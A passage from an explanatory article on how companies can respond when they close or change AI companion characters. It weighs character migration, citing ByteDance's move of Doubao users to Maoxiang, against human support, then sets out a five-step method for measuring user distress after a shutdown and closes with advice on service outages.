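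Migration is the most disputed choice. It can spare an attached user a loss she never chose, and Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University quoted by Sixth Tone, wants platforms to offer it along with ways to mourn and save memories. The main objection is that it prolongs dependence. It may also fail to prevent the loss. Doubao's users could recreate a character on Maoxiang but could not transfer its memories, and some found the new version's voice and manner wrong, so they lost the character a second time. ByteDance also had a commercial reason to send users to another of its apps.

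Migrating a character could prolong a user's dependence, but for someone with a harmless attachment, it prolongs only something she values. A company usually can't tell reliably which users are dependent, so it should transfer a character only when a user asks, and warn them that the character may seem different. Someone who has been trying to stop could then let the old character go without having to refuse a new one.

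Human support is the only choice here that doesn't depend on software or stored chats. It could range from a trained person answering messages to a referral for therapy. Chen Yu argues that people recover only when others acknowledge their distress, which society seldom does for this kind of loss. But support costs money, and some users have no one to turn to or would be ashamed to ask. A link to a crisis line is cheap, but it creates an externality by shifting the cost of the closure to a public service or charity.

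### Checking the effect

The number of complaints is a poor measure of whether a response worked. Complaints fall when people recover, but also when they give up and leave. A company that is changing or closing a companion could check like this:

1. Before the announcement, ask a sample of consenting users about their sleep, their loneliness, how often they see other people and whether they have tried to stop.
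2. If the law and the budget allow, assign users at random to different end dates or different lengths of taper.
3. Ask the same questions a week and three months after each person's access ends, and include people who have moved to another app.
4. Report the results separately for users who were dependent, attached or neither.
5. Decide in advance how much serious distress would make the company slow down or bring in more support.

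A company should not delay an urgent protection to run an experiment, but it can usually vary the support it offers even when the closing date is fixed.

An outage needs a smaller response. A status page on a separate server could have shown the woman who lay awake that her conversations were safe and when to expect the service back. If she also wanted to rely on the character less, she could set an earlier bedtime limit on her chats and keep it for a few weeks. Her sleep during that time would show whether the limit was helping or causing more nights like the one during the outage.
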